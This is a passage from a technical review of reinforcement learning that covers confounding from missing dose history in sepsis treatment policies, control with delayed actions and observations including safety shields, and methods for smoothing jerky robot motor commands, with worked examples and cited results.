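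An invented example illustrates how large the error can be. Suppose 100 patients have had little past treatment and 100 have had a lot, and both groups have the same measurements this hour. Assume also that, within each group, the treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike.

| | Treated now | Not treated now |
|---|---|---|
| Little past treatment | 72 of 80 survive (90%) | 17 of 20 survive (85%) |
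| Much past treatment | 10 of 20 survive (50%) | 48 of 80 survive (60%) |
| Both groups together | 82 of 100 survive (82%) | 65 of 100 survive (65%) |

Treatment raises survival by 5 points in the first group and lowers it by 10 points in the second. A learner whose state omits past doses has only the bottom row, where treatment appears to raise survival by 17 points. It therefore treats everyone and predicts that 82% will survive.

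In fact, 70% would survive, the average of 90% and 50%. The doctors in the example achieved 73.5% survival, and treating nobody would have achieved 72.5%. A policy with past doses in its state could treat only the first group and reach 75%.

This is the opposite of the error in the overnight-notes example, where a useful drug appeared harmful.

The table covers a single decision. Over several decisions there is a second error, because each dose moves the patient closer to the heavily treated group. If the state includes the total dose so far, the Q-learning target for this hour's dose uses the lower value of a more heavily treated patient in the next hour. If the state omits the total, the dose changes the next state only through the measurements, so the target leaves out any harm they don't yet show.

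### Why smoother dosing would not help

The York policy jumped between doses under a reward that did not penalize jumps. Its Q-values could have been accurate for that reward, and a limit on dose changes would still have removed the jumps. In the example above, the Q-values are wrong, so the same limit would only delay an excessive dose. The policy could then keep giving that dose without breaking the limit.

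More records of the same kind would not help either. With ten times as many patients, the pooled survival rates would still be 82% and 65%, with smaller margins of error. Off-policy evaluation with the same state would have the same error. Half of the patients in the example received treatment, so importance sampling would give each treated patient a weight of two and estimate 82% survival for a policy that treats everyone.

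### Reasons to doubt the explanation

Lu and colleagues offer confounding as a hypothesis but did not test it separately. The hypothesis requires doctors to give less treatment to patients who have already had a lot. This is plausible for fluids, which doctors often give in large amounts at the start and then restrict. It is less plausible for vasopressors, because a pump that was running an hour ago is usually still running now. If heavily treated patients are the ones who keep getting the drug, leaving out past doses could make the drug look worse than it is.

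Other sepsis policies have under-treated patients. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* describes an experiment in which learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected treatments that rarely appeared in these patients' records.

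Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found something similar in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* when they rebuilt the AI Clinician with data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. The policy recommended no treatment for one patient whose mean blood pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period. They blame how the system represented patients and how its designers evaluated it. An incomplete state can therefore lead to over-treatment or under-treatment, depending on which patients received treatment in the records.

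Over-treatment can also occur when the state includes some treatment history. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, with fluid balance among the state variables, and compared its recommendations with patients' medical notes. One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both fluids and vasopressors. The policy recommended restarting them, with 848 millilitres of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor dose of 0.13.

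The reason was probably a small sample. In that patient's state, doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of the 161 patients treated this way survived. Only six patients in the records received the treatment the policy chose, and all six survived. If the true survival rate were 92% for both treatments, all six would still survive about 60% of the time. The algorithm compared the two averages without accounting for the number of patients in each.

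Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states in which doctors had chosen the policy's recommended action least often. The doctors' usual choice was no vasopressor in 99 of them, but the policy recommended one in 87, often at a high dose.

In the Lu experiment, removing past doses from the state raised the recommended doses. Small samples alone do not explain the increase, since both versions learned from the same patients. But removing past doses may have changed the reward as well as the state, because the model that predicted mortality for the reward also used the recurrent network's summary.

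### How much the results depend on other choices

Other design choices changed the recommendations a great deal. When Lu and colleagues switched from one-hour to four-hour steps, their main policy recommended vasopressors 40% more often and fluid without a vasopressor 34% less often. With the GRU, the same switch mainly increased fluids, and the policy recommended the maximum fluid dose more than twice as often. Lu and colleagues had no medical or statistical reason to prefer either network.

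The policies also recommended high fluid doses more often when the rewards were based on long-term survival and the SOFA score at the end of the stay. One version recommended the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time.

The learned policy also depended on the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. Lu and colleagues trained most versions five times and kept the run with the highest estimated value. Runs of the main version had similar estimated values but differed considerably in how often they recommended each vasopressor dose, so the estimates gave little basis for choosing between them. Versions without past doses were especially sensitive to the seed.

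A single policy with high doses would therefore be weak evidence that missing treatment history caused them. The result is more convincing because doses rose with both types of network and there was an independent reason to expect treatment history to matter. The exact figures, such as 1.6 or 3.1, could easily change with another seed or step length.

### Choosing a summary of past treatment

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* mentions three ways to record past treatment with a drug such as a vasopressor in the state: the last dose, the cumulative dose, or every dose with its time. The right choice depends on the clinical problem. A policy needs the last dose to avoid a sudden change in dosing, but to avoid fluid overload it needs something closer to a running total, preferably minus the fluid that has left the body. The two totals that Lu and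 colleagues added help with overload but not with sudden changes, because the same total can come from a drug that stopped hours ago or one that is still running.

The learned policy also depends on how the algorithm compresses the state. Another experiment from the same paper used a clustering algorithm to form 100 states from patients' current measurements, much as the AI Clinician did. Four repetitions with different random starts produced policies that agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. Adding a dose to the clustering input doesn't guarantee that the states will separate patients by dose, because it is only one of dozens of variables that determine which patients count as similar. This may partly explain why fluid balance did not prevent the recommendation for the bypass patient.

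Long time steps can also mix up cause and effect. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure plummets, then recovers after a vasopressor, all within four hours. The summary of that period may show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, so a policy could learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. The shifted steps in the Lu experiment avoid this error because each one ends when treatment begins.

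Jeter and colleagues also object that the AI Clinician's states contain no trends, so a falling blood pressure can look the same as a rising one.

A recurrent network can retain trends that nobody has explicitly defined. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an LSTM to compress each patient's history into 128 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the original measurements. Their deep Q-network had an estimated value of 4.23 with this summary and 4.06 with a summary of the current measurements alone, compared with 3.76 for the doctors.

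The gain was larger for a simpler policy, which found the most similar patients in the records and copied the treatments of those who survived. Its estimated value rose from 3.73 to 4.46. That makes sense, because the summary determines which patients count as similar. But all these figures come from off-policy evaluation, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

It is unclear whether the state in the Peng system included past doses. Lu and colleagues classify the system as having no treatment history, but Peng and colleagues' table of variables includes the maximum vasopressor dose, the fluid given in the current four hours and the total fluid given so far. The table covers both patient attributes and treatments, so the doses may be listed only to define the actions. If the current dose was in the state, it would cause the same problem as the ambiguous York feature.

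A network trained to reconstruct measurements may discard information needed for treatment decisions. In *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead trained networks to predict the patient's next measurements from earlier measurements and treatments. The 33 measurements include no doses, but the recurrent networks also received each past treatment as one of 25 actions, so their summaries could include it.

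Three of six recurrent designs led to policies with higher estimated values than a design with no memory, and the other three did worse. Accurate prediction did not guarantee a good policy. The design with the lowest prediction error, 0.465, was among the three that did worse than the memoryless design, whose error was 0.480. A network can predict tomorrow's sodium level well and still lose information needed to choose a dose.

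Each of these comparisons changed how the network handled the whole history, so none isolates the effect of past doses. The Lu experiment removed the doses but kept the memory of measurements, so it is more informative on this point, despite its instability.

### Feature lists in 2026

Three sepsis papers from 2026 still leave past doses of fluid and vasopressor out of the state, according to their full tables of state variables. Three papers, two of them from the same research group in Singapore, are too few to show how common this omission is. It was not universal a year earlier, since the policy of Zou and colleagues in the previous section included the current norepinephrine dose in its state.

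*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 variables. These include urine output, total fluid output and time since sepsis began, but not fluid input, so the policy cannot calculate how much fluid has accumulated. Time since sepsis began may partly stand in for past treatment, because patients who have been ill longer have usually received more. Tan and colleagues chose these variables to match earlier sepsis studies and make results comparable, which may help explain why the same gaps recur.

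The second paper, *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), is harder to classify. In its system, a language model proposes treatments, a patient model predicts how the patient would respond, and the language model then makes its choice. The paper's description of the state mentions treatment-history variables, but the table of 42 variables contains no doses. However, the patient model receives the sequence of past treatments, so its predictions can give the language model information about them.

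Some of the system's training examples may also have included doses directly. The guideline rules that Wu and colleagues used to generate these examples refer to earlier fluids and to whether the patient is currently on a vasopressor. The prompt template in the paper abbreviates the patient data, so it doesn't show whether doses were included.

Their safety measures would not detect gradual over-treatment. They define extreme overdosing as recommending a high vasopressor dose when the mean blood pressure is above 95, so a policy could give large amounts of fluid every four hours for three days without meeting the definition.

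Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, list 46 variables without past doses, but they discourage heavy treatment through the reward:

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

Φ scores how close the patient's measurements are to a healthy range, C(a) is a penalty that rises with the dose, and λ is the weight on that penalty. The resulting policies gave lower doses than policies trained with conventional rewards.

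A penalty on every dose lowers the value of treatment for all patients, including those who need it. In the example with two groups, the policy would treat everyone if the penalty were worth less than 17 points of survival, giving 70% survival, and nobody if it were higher, giving 72.5%. No value of λ reaches the 75% that comes from treating only the patients with little past treatment, because the policy cannot distinguish them from the others.

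## Control when actions take effect late

Past doses matter in sepsis treatment because they have already changed the patient, but a past command can also matter because it has not taken effect yet. Water keeps warming for a while after a heater switches off, a radio link delays a drone's instructions, and a camera image is slightly old by the time software has processed it. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, cites work in which delay was one of the two main obstacles to learning on a real robot.

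### A heater with a two-step delay

Suppose an insulated water tank is at 36 degrees and should be at 40. A controller can add up to 2 degrees of heat at each step, but every command takes effect two steps late, so heat commanded at step 0 first appears in the reading at step 3 instead of step 1. A memoryless policy commands enough heat to raise the latest reading to 40, up to the maximum of 2 degrees. Another policy also receives the two commands that have not taken effect yet. It adds them to the reading and commands heat only if the total is below 40.

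| Step | Reading only: temperature | Command | With pending commands: temperature | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 2 | 36 | 2 |
| 1 | 36 | 2 | 36 | 2 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 38 | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 42 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 6 | 44 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The memoryless policy stops sending heating commands at step 4, when the tank reaches 40 degrees, but two earlier commands take effect afterwards and raise it to 44. If the unit could also cool the tank by up to 2 degrees a step, the same policy would make the temperature swing between 36 and 44 forever.

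The reading is 36 at steps 0, 1 and 2, but the right commands are 2, 2 and 0. No deterministic memoryless policy can produce these commands, because it always gives the same command for the same reading. Such a policy can still avoid overshooting by reacting less strongly, much like the memoryless policy under a rate limit. If it orders a fixed fraction of the shortfall at each step, the largest fraction that never overshoots is 4/27, or about 15%. With that fraction, the tank is still half a degree too cold at step 10.

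### The buffer of pending actions

With a delay of m steps, the standard *augmented state* is the last observed state plus the m actions that it does not yet reflect:

x_t = (s_{t−m}, a_{t−m}, …, a_{t−1})

This version is for late observations. For late actions, the first entry is the current state s_t and the rest is the same.

At each step, the oldest action in the buffer takes effect, and the observed state changes with the same probabilities as in the problem without delay. That action then leaves the buffer, and the newly chosen one joins at the other end. The augmented state therefore has the Markov property. An optimal policy for this enlarged problem is also optimal for the delayed one, and ordinary learning algorithms can search for it without modification.

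Late sensors and late actuators lead to the same construction because the same information is missing. If the heater acts at once but the thermometer is two steps behind, a reading of 36 and two recent commands of 2 mean that the tank is already at 40. With a slow heater, they mean that the tank will be at 40 when the next command acts. The right command is zero in both cases. The delays add up, so one step in the sensor and one in the heater require a buffer of two commands, a result Liotet credits to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht.

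The buffer is no longer a complete summary if the reward arrives immediately while the observation is late, because the reward then gives some information about the current situation. The usual formulation avoids this by delaying the reward as much as the observation.

The newest entry in the buffer is the last command, so a policy with this state can also respect a rate limit.

The buffer restores the information that the delay hid, but the agent still can't predict chance events. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, by Derman, Dalal and Mannor, gives an example with two situations that swap with probability 0.8 at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns 1 if its action fits the situation when the action takes effect. With a delay of m steps, its best chance of being right is (1 + 0.6^m)/2, which is 80% for one step, 68% for two and 54% for five.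 Liotet proves more generally that a longer delay never raises the best achievable return.

### Random delays

Delays over a wireless network vary from message to message. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) measured these delays between a computer and a flying robot, and proposed a state with three parts: the last observation, the last K actions, and the current observation and action delays. K is the longest possible total delay.

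The state should include the delays because the buffer alone can be ambiguous. Suppose the thermometer reading is sometimes current and sometimes two steps old. If it shows 36 and the last two commands were both 2, the tank is at 36 when the reading is current and at 40 when it is two steps old.

A simpler approach is to make every delay equally long. The "conservative agent" in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) holds back each observation until the maximum delay has passed. Any method for constant delays then works unchanged, and the policy doesn't need each message's delay as an input. The paper describes this as free of performance loss, but the comparison is with a constant delay at the maximum. By Liotet's rule, holding back fresher observations may lower the best achievable return and cannot raise it.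 The method also requires a known maximum delay and fails if a message arrives later than that.

### How fast the augmented state space grows

With |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of m, there are |S| × |A|^m augmented states. A maze with 100 positions and four moves has 1,600 of them at a delay of two, 102,400 at a delay of five and about 107 billion at a delay of fifteen. Adding one pending action to the AI Clinician's state would have multiplied its number of states by 25, to 18,750, more than the number of admissions it was trained on.

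This affects computation as well as data. Derman and colleagues prove that policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy, can need a number of rounds proportional to the number of augmented states.

A neural network does not store a separate value for each augmented state, and each step of delay adds only one action to its input. But it still has to learn from experience what each sequence of pending actions will lead to, which gets harder as the sequences get longer.

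### Predicting the state in which an action will take effect

The heater policy added the two pending commands to the reading and used the total, so it did not need a separate rule for each pair of commands. Derman and colleagues generalise this in an algorithm called Delayed-Q. It learns a model of a single step, applies the model once for each of the m pending actions, and passes the predicted state to an ordinary Q-function. During training, it pairs each action with the state in which the action took effect rather than the state in which the policy chose it. The pending actions are still necessary for the model's prediction, but the Q-function does not take them as input, so it is as small as it would be without delay.

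A single predicted state can be badly wrong if the future is uncertain. In the paper's example, an object starts in the middle and tends to keep drifting in whichever direction it first moves. After a long delay, it is probably far to the left or far to the right, but a single estimate may put it in the middle, where it almost certainly isn't.

Predicting a probability for every possible current state avoids that error but still discards useful information. Liotet constructs a problem with a two-step delay in which two different histories leave the agent equally likely to be in either of two situations. After one history, the next observation will reveal the situation, so the agent can choose a first action that works well only if it can adapt the second. After the other, it has to choose both actions without knowing the situation, and a different first action is better. A policy with the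 full buffer can distinguish the histories and earns 13.75 on average, while one that receives only the probabilities earns at most 12.5.

### Policies that change with time

Derman and colleagues also claim that the buffer is unnecessary in principle. According to their theorem, a policy that depends on the latest state and the time, but not on the pending actions, can always achieve the maximum reward. This is easy to accept in a deterministic problem with a known start, because the time determines which actions are pending. The sequence "2, 2, then 0" in the table above is such a policy.

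The claim seems too strong when chance plays a role. Suppose the tank is at 40 and loses 2 degrees at some random moment. The reading will be 38 for three steps, and the right commands are 2, 0 and 0. A policy with a clock cannot determine how long ago the drop happened. To respond at once whenever it happens, the policy must order 2 at every reading of 38, so the tank overshoots to 44. The proof matches how often each action follows each old state, but the reward depends on the state when the action takes effect, which also depends on the commands in between.

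Their numerical support has a similar weakness. In the example with two swapping situations and a delay of two, they report a return of 1.67 for the best policy that changes with time and a theoretical 1.36 for the best one that does not. But the swaps do not depend on the actions, so the latest state already holds everything useful. No policy can be right more than 68% of the time, which gives a return of 1.36 with their discount factor of 0.5. The search simulated a very large number of policies and may have picked some that were lucky. This does not count against Delayed-Q, which does use the pending actions.

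### Merging equivalent augmented states

Many augmented states call for the same action. In the heater example, a reading of 36 leads to 38 degrees whether the pending commands are 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1, and so does a reading of 38 with nothing pending. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) merges augmented states that give the same probabilities for the current state. If the dynamics are deterministic and the delay is fixed, at most |S| merged states remain, an optimal policy for the merged problem is also optimal for the delayed one, and the data needed is of the same order as without delay.

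With random dynamics, two augmented states rarely give exactly the same probabilities. The method can then merge states whose probabilities are close. The resulting loss is bounded, but the policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. In Liotet's counterexample, even identical probabilities do not justify merging.

For robots with continuous movements, finding the equivalent states is impractical, so Lee, Kim and Han instead realign the training record after the late observations arrive, as if there had been no delay. Their algorithm, D²HPG, trains a delay-free policy on the realigned record and pulls a second policy, which has to act under delay, towards the first. The second policy still receives the whole buffer.

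### Two experiments

Derman and colleagues compared Delayed-Q with Q-learning that ignored the delay and Q-learning on the augmented state. The tasks were mazes, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and eight Atari games, with delays of 5, 15 and 25 steps. Delayed-Q had the best average return in 39 of 42 comparisons. In the maze, Q-learning that ignored the delay failed in every run, and the table for the augmented state became too large for the computer's memory at long delays. On a pole-balancing task with random variation in the masses, Q-learning on the augmented state did moderately well up to a delay of 15 and failed at 25, while Delayed-Q still performed well.

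In the Atari games, which account for 24 of the 42 comparisons, Delayed-Q predicted the future with the game simulator instead of a learned model. This is a large advantage, and a real robot has no such simulator of its surroundings.

Lee, Kim and Han tested six simulated robots with delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps. All the methods built on *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. The table shows the average return for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that scored 8,608 without delay. BPQL is an earlier method that gives the buffer to the policy but not to the value estimate. D²HPG uses BPQL as a component.

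| Method | Delay 5 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| Predicts the current state | 1,753 | 555 | 553 |
| Full augmented state | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| BPQL | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 |
| D²HPG | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

D²HPG was best on all six robots at a delay of 20, but on only four of the six at delays of 5 and 10. At a delay of 5 it was barely better than BPQL on HalfCheetah, so merging helps mainly when the delay is long. At a delay of 10, strong random noise in the movements (standard deviation 10% of the maximum action) reduced its scores to 65–84% of their noise-free level on the five robots reported.

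The method that predicts the current state, adapted from Delayed-Q, did worse than the plain augmented state on five of the six robots at a delay of 5. A small error in the first predicted step grows over the following steps, probably faster for a running body than for a pole on a cart. Prediction therefore depends heavily on the model's accuracy.

These scores are averages over all of training, so a low score can mean slow learning rather than a poor final policy. On one four-legged robot, a competing method scored 4,373 with a delay of 5, while soft actor-critic scored 3,279 without delay. This suggests that the delay-free baseline was far from optimal, but it doesn't contradict Liotet's rule, which concerns the best possible policies.

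### Safety limits under delay

Both experiments measured return, not how often a robot broke a safety limit. A high return is weak evidence of safety here, because delay can make a violation unavoidable before any reading shows it. Suppose the tank must never exceed 42 degrees. At step 3 of the first table, the reading is 38 and the memoryless policy commands 2 more degrees. A safety check that adds this command to the reading gets 40 and allows it. But the two pending commands will already bring the tank to 42, so the new one will bring it to 44, and the heater cannot cool the tank to prevent this.

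A *shield* is a program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, built one that accounts for pending actions. They treat control as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move, and compute which actions keep the system safe forever. A shield needs only the current state when there is no delay, but with a delay of m steps it also needs the m pending actions. It allows only actions that are safe whatever the environment did during the delay, which is much stricter than checking one predicted state.

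The same growth problem occurs here, so the algorithm increases the delay one step at a time and discards states that are already unsafe at a shorter delay. Computing the shield for two cars at a crossing took 13 seconds with a delay of one step, 48 seconds with two steps and 167 seconds with three.

The shields were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driver and half-second time steps. At the longest delay, 1.5 seconds, another car travelling at 20 metres per second has moved 30 metres since the last observation. The shield braked earlier as the delay grew, and it prevented collisions in every crossing scenario tested. In a test with pedestrians, rounding errors in the model occasionally left the shield unable to certify any action as safe, but no violation followed. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents the same approach and also covers shields that restrict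 actions in advance.

This caution lowers performance. In a grid where a robot collects treasures while avoiding a child, the average score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a delay of three, and the shield intervened about a third more often.

The guarantee holds only if the true delay never exceeds the assumed maximum and the model includes everything that can happen in the environment. In the driving tests, the designers met the second condition by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking power. They had to write that model by hand, so the guarantee does not extend to a learned model like the one in Delayed-Q, whose errors have no known bound.

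Merging augmented states also causes a problem if the limit applies to a total rather than to each moment. A tank that went from 38 to 40 and stayed there is now at the same temperature as one that stayed at 38 for a step and then rose to 40, so the method would merge the two. But the first tank has spent one step longer at 40. If time there does damage, the state has to include the damage so far as well as the pending commands.

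## Jerky motor commands in robots

A learned policy for a robot typically sends new commands to the motors 30 to 100 times a second. Even when every command takes effect immediately, the policy may alternate between strong commands in opposite directions, so the motors work hard while the robot barely moves. This heats the motors, wears out gears and bearings, and wastes power. The sepsis policy's sudden dose changes are the same problem on a much longer timescale.

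*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Neuroflight, a learned controller for a four-rotor drone. Its commands oscillated so much that the motors could overheat. The drone drew 22.87 amps in flight, compared with 8.07 amps under a conventional controller. Only a handful of the policies trained this way were fit to fly.

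Oscillation can also cause a policy that works well in simulation to fail on a real robot. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained policies to keep a robot arm's hand within 5 centimetres of a target for one second. The policies succeeded in 88.5% of simulated trials. On the real arm, the best policy oscillated more widely than it had in simulation and reached one of 36 targets.

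### Why learned policies flicker

An ordinary reward does not depend on how the robot's commands change, so training does not favor steady ones. Mysore and colleagues built a simple task to show this. The policy receives its distance from a goal and chooses how far to move, so the best action is to move exactly that distance. The trained policies instead gave nearly the maximum command in one direction or the other, and kept switching between the two near the goal.

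Simulators make this worse when their motors respond instantly. According to *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020), the policy then learns abrupt motions that earn a high reward but that no real motor can produce. The random noise that algorithms add to actions for exploration may also contribute. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, argue that some of this rapidly changing noise happens to earn a high reward, and the policy learns to reproduce it.

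Another cause is the *critic*, the network that estimates Q(s, a). Many algorithms train the policy to choose the action with the highest estimate. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) points out that the shape of these estimates therefore determines the policy's stability. If a hard left and a hard right turn have almost equal estimates, a tiny change in the state can change which is higher.

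### Sensor noise and real change

A command can change because the robot's situation changed or because the sensor reading was noisy. Ahn and colleagues separate the two with a short formula. Let the observation be o = s + ε, where s is the true state and ε is the sensor error, and let μ(o) be the policy's action. Then

da/dt = J(o) · ds/dt + J(o) · dε/dt

J is the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each part of the action changes when each part of the observation changes slightly. The first term is the response to real movement and the second is the response to noise.

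Suppose a balancing robot changes its torque by 10 units for every degree of measured tilt. If the robot tilts by half a degree between two readings, the torque changes by 5 units. If the sensor error also goes from −0.1 to +0.1 degrees, the torque changes by another 2 units. Halving the policy's sensitivity reduces the change caused by the error to 1 unit, but it also reduces the response to the real tilt to 2.5 units.

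A memoryless policy cannot distinguish sensor noise from a real change if its state contains only the latest reading. If the state also included several past readings, the policy could average out some of the noise, but it would respond to real changes a little late.

The formula also explains why a policy can be smooth in simulation but jerky on a robot. Without simulated sensor noise, the second term is zero no matter how sensitive the policy is.

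### Rewarding small changes

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − λ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

The double bars measure the size of the difference across all motors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward now depends on the previous action, so that action belongs in the state. Suppose λ is 1 and the robot's next command is 1. The penalty is 1 if the last command was 0, and 0 if the last command was also 1. If both cases are equally common, a critic without the last command learns an average penalty of 0.5, which is wrong in both. A policy without the last command also cannot increase a command gradually from its previous value, as in the dose table at the start.

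Designers of walking robots often include the last action in the state by default. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), it accounts for 12 of the 48 numbers in a four-legged robot's state. The paper's stated reason is that the policy can learn how its actions change later states, which would apply even without a penalty.

Ahmed and colleagues included the last three actions in the state and compared penalties on the first, second and third differences between successive actions. The first difference is the formula above. The second, a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}, is the change in the first from one step to the next, and the third is the change in the second. The table shows the results for a simulated two-legged runner and a one-legged hopper, with jerkiness measured by the spread of the third difference.

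| Penalty on | Runner: reward | Jerkiness | Hopper: reward | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,052 | 6.81 | 1,977 | 8.01 |
| First difference | 990 | 2.81 | 1,711 | 2.57 |
| Second difference | 937 | 1.73 | 1,577 | 2.83 |
| Third difference | 725 | 1.44 | 1,379 | 1.82 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the third difference is the best one to penalize. Their comparison favours it, because they also use it to measure jerkiness and they gave all three penalties the same weight of 0.1. If a command alternates between 0 and 1, the squared first difference is 1 and the squared third difference is 16, so the penalty on the third difference is sixteen times as strong. A heavier penalty on the first difference might work as well. For the runner, a weight of 0.1 on the first difference already removed 59% of the jerkiness and reduced its reward by 6%.

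Penalties on the second and third differences of a motor command can't replace a rate limit as a safety measure, because they don't discourage fast, steady changes. If a command rises by 0.5 at every step, its second and third differences are zero, so neither penalty applies.

In a simulation of a building's heating and ventilation, the third penalty reduced equipment switching by 60%.

The weight of the penalty for jerky commands needs tuning for each task. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, tested several weights on a real quadrotor. Some fast flights failed when the weight was too small, and the drone was less agile and followed its path less accurately when the weight was too large. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier reports that penalties in the reward can increase oscillation when the task reward is rare.

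A penalty for jerky motion can also undermine a safety constraint. The lunar robot in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* learns with a method that multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the size of a constraint violation. Because the reward includes any penalties, breaking a limit also reduces the penalty for jerky motion. If the task reward is 1 and the penalty is 3, the total is −2. A violation with δ = 0.5 changes the total to −1, so the robot gets a higher reward by breaking the limit.

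The incentive reverses in this way only if the total is negative. The paper prevents this by rewarding small changes instead of penalizing large ones, which keeps every term positive.

### Regularising the policy itself

A penalty in the reward affects the policy only indirectly, through trial and error. Mysore and colleagues instead added two terms to the objective that the policy network is trained to maximise, a method they call CAPS:

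J_CAPS = J − λ_T · ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S · ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖

J is the usual objective and π(s) is the policy's action in state s. The first new term, called the *temporal* term, penalizes the difference between the current policy's actions in two successive states from the training data. The second, called the *spatial* term, penalizes the difference between its actions in s_t and in a nearby state s̄, which the algorithm generates by adding a little random noise to s_t. The spatial term reduces the policy's sensitivity to sensor noise.

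The York loss term for sepsis had almost no gradient because it depended on which of 25 doses had the highest estimate. Motor commands vary continuously, so both CAPS terms change smoothly with the network's weights and gradient descent can reduce them. Neither term needs the state to include the previous action, because each compares two outputs of the same policy.

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real quadrotor with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The score in the last column combines the strength and frequency of oscillations in the commands, so a lower score means smoother commands. PID is the conventional controller, which responds to the current error, its running total and its rate of change.

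| Controller | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Current (amps) | Score (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The claim that CAPS used almost 80% less power comes from the fall in current from 22.87 to 4.86 amps. The saving compared with PID was 40%. The drone followed the pilot's instructions less accurately with CAPS, with an error almost 80% larger than Neuroflight's, but Mysore and colleagues considered this acceptable for flight.

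The saving may not be due entirely to CAPS. Neuroflight was trained with a complicated reward designed to encourage smoothness, and Mysore and colleagues suspect that its policy overfitted to that reward in simulation. They trained the CAPS policies with a simpler reward. They also compared ten CAPS policies with only one Neuroflight policy, although it was the best its developers had.

The rows with one term are more informative because they also used the simpler reward. The temporal term alone scored 0.056 in simulation and 1.10 in flight, about twenty times worse. The formula for sensor noise predicts this gap if the term mainly controls the response to real change.

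### Regularisation in 2026

Adding random noise to a state can produce states that the robot would never reach. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* avoids this with a method called ASAP. A second output of the policy network predicts, from the previous state, which action the policy will choose next. Several next states are possible, so the best prediction is an average over their actions. One loss term pulls the action towards the prediction, another trains the prediction, and a third penalizes second differences of the actions.

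Across six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the oscillation score by 43.3% on average with PPO and by 27.9% with soft actor-critic. On a simulated robot arm, the average distance from the target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres, so less oscillation also made the arm more precise.

Xie and colleagues directly penalize the policy's sensitivity by adding 10 · ‖J‖² to the loss, where J is the Jacobian of the action a with respect to the simulated body's state s. With an ordinary network, this makes each training round take about 1.5 times as long. They therefore designed a policy of the form a = K·s + k + â, where â is the pose in a recorded human motion. The network computes K and k from the recording alone, so the Jacobian is K.

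They trained a simulated human figure to copy three motions and measured how much of the commands' energy was above 10 hertz, roughly the limit of human control. The table gives the percentages.

| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Action-change penalty, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Action-change penalty, weight 1 | 1.5 | failed | 0.5 |
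| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty, linear policy | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

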